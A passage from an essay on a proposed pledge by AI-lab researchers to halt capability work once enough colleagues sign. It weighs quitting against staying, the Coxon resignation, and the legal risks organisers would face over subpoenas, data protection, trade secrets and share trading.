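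Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are worried and 100 of them leave. If the lab replaces all 100 and only a tenth of the replacements are worried, it will have 210 worried researchers. It will have lost some experience and almost a third of the people who might object to a reckless decision. Those who want worried staff to stay also argue that labs without them would have disclosed less about this year's incidents.

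Zvi disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He argues that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". But he also thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they appear to, since both want a global pause.

Coxon's resignation is good evidence for Zvi's view. The LessWrong exchange on refusing capability work points out that the resignation also led colleagues at a secretive company to say publicly what they thought. But this depended on colleagues who were still there, and fewer could have confirmed what he said if the most worried researchers had already left. A tenth resignation would probably also get less attention than the first.

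The two sides also disagree about whether safety work can be kept separate from capability work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and helped turn chatbots into successful products. Critics of staying at labs see this as a reason to distrust safety jobs there. Their opponents reply that useful safety methods usually improve models too, so anyone who avoids all capability work will contribute little to safety. Pledgers would face the same problem when a halt began, because they would have to decide which projects they could still work on.

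A conditional pledge is a decent answer to part of the dispute because signers stay and keep their influence until enough others are ready, and then stop work temporarily. One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities has written that they would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way, but didn't believe enough of them did. A tally could change that person's mind, and nobody would have to quit to find out how many others agree.

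But the pledge could produce the outcome that Alexander fears. When it triggers, the site publishes a list of the most worried people at every lab. If the labs found grounds to fire them, or quietly avoided hiring anyone on the list, they would lose much of their internal opposition at once. Refusing to hire someone because of protected activity is illegal but very hard to prove. Signers would reduce this risk if they committed to return together and to make reinstatement a condition of ending the strike.

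### Risks to the organisers

The organisers would hold a list of signers that several very rich companies might want and could seek through a lawsuit. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. The subpoena demanded Calvin's private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees, among others. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Encode later helped back *Pacing the Frontier*, so a pledge site's organisers could expect similar attention.

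Organisers would have some defences against demands for names and messages. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped a state from forcing a civil rights group to hand over its membership list, and courts have since protected some private campaign messages in civil cases. The Labor Board also treats employees' organising as confidential unless the employer has a strong enough reason to see the evidence. A judge could still order disclosure, and even a successful defence could cost a small nonprofit hundreds of thousands of dollars. Organisers should hire a lawyer and agree on a policy for deleting messages before they collect any names, because destroying records once a lawsuit looks likely can be illegal.

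A leak would also create legal problems for the organisers. British data protection law gives special protection to information that reveals political opinions, philosophical beliefs or union membership, and a list of DeepMind staff willing to halt AI work could well reveal all three. The organisers would normally have to report a serious breach to the regulator within 72 hours, and the maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A volunteer group would be fined far less, but even a small fine might force it to close.

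Signers might also reveal trade secrets to the organisers. An engineer who says she is worried about an unannounced model may be giving one away, and her employer could sue both her and the person she told. The sign-up form therefore shouldn't ask about specific projects. Federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official in order to report a suspected crime, so organisers should send anyone with evidence of a crime to a lawyer.

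Organisers could also face lawsuits for encouraging people to break their contracts. The risk is greater in Britain, where someone who persuades employees to stop work can be liable unless the stoppage is part of a genuine trade dispute. In the United States, such a claim is harder to make because most lab staff can leave whenever they like. If an American pledge group began negotiating with employers, it might legally become a labour organisation and have to file public reports on its officers and finances.

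Finally, opponents would accuse the organisers of manipulating the public. Fortune (2026) reported that after Coxon resigned, the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and of giving no specific examples of negligence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News likewise said Coxon had revealed no wrongdoing. A pledge would be more exposed to this complaint, because a count such as "Org C: 125" includes no names or reasons, whereas Coxon gave his name and some reasons. The organisers could partly answer the complaint by publishing their funding, refusing money from any lab or rival, and letting an outside auditor check the count.

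The organisers, auditors and holders of the names should promise not to trade in AI companies' shares, and publish that promise before the first person signs. Someone who knows that a walkout is two signatures away could make a large profit by betting against a listed lab's shares, and trading on information that signers gave in confidence could be securities fraud.
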